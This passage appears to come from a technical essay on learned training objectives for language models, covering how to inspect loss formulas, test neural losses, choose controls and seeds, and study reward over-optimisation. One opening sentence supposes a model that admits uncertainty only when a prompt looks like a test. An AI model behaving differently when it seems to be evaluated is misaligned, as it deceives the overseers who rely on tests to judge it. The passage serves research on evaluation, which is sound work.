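Whoever is right, a better loss can remove a bad incentive but doesn't by itself determine how a model behaves on prompts it wasn't trained on. Emergent misalignment and the experiment with strings of *a*s and *b*s both showed this gap. For example, if all the training prompts look like tests, no loss could distinguish a model that admits uncertainty on every question from one that does so only when the prompt looks like a test.

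### Reading a formula and testing a network

Some faults in an objective are visible before anyone trains a model with it. Algebra shows that $-p$ barely trains a model on unfamiliar names, and a plot of DiscoPOP shows the bump at its starting point. Sahoo and Shenk also wrote a score for how authoritative a legal answer looks, giving citations a weight of 40%, jargon 35% and length 25%. They found from the formula that the score mostly measures length, because it divides all three by a number that suits only length, so an extra citation hardly changes the result.

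A neural loss that takes text as input has no comparable formula to inspect, so the developer has to test it. The developer can change a single feature of a response, such as an expression of doubt, and see how the loss and its gradient change. The developer can also try inputs outside the range the search covered, where the loss networks of Alfano and colleagues behaved irregularly. These tests can find only the faults that someone thinks to look for. A written formula that imitates the network, like TA-MPO, is easier to inspect but also needs testing.

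### How to test a learned objective

A fair test uses behaviours that played no part in the search. If the outer measure was accuracy in maths, the developer should also check honesty, refusals, coding and any behaviour that the measure might have damaged. The test should also cover other model families, larger models and, because of short-horizon bias, longer training runs. If the reward is learned, the developer should test it under stronger optimisation than they plan to use, to find where true quality starts to fall.

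The 2022 and 2026 studies of over-optimisation are good examples to follow. Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-$n$ formula before they ran the larger test. Aouad and colleagues used 128 new prompts, three sizes of reward model and two optimisation methods, and repeated the work with noisy labels.

Each method needs to be run with several random seeds because two runs with the same loss can differ. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes eight runs of each method for a true gain of 1 point to be twice its standard error, and 32 for a gain of half a point. The final test questions must also be separate from the ones that guided the search, or the winning candidate may have won mostly by luck, as in EvoRank.

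The comparison that researchers most often leave out concerns the feedback. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled problems and uses them to learn a loss. Four kinds of run, with the same total compute including the search, would show whether that was a good use of them:

| Run | Loss on the main training data | Use of the 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NLL | None |
| Direct fine-tuning | NLL | Extra training examples |
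| Tuned baseline | NLL or another hand-made loss | Choosing the settings and the data |
| Learned objective | Learned loss | Fitting the loss |

If the learned objective beats only the baseline, the gain may come entirely from the labelled problems. If it beats direct fine-tuning but not the tuned baseline, the developer could have got the same benefit from ordinary tuning. The tests of V-pretraining did not include a comparison with direct fine-tuning.

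A learned objective is most likely to help when the developer has feedback from one set of tasks and wants to use it on another. CaMeLS learned its token weights from questions about some documents, and those weights then helped models learn from other documents. Fine-tuning on the original questions could not have done this, because it would not have taught the models the facts in the new documents.
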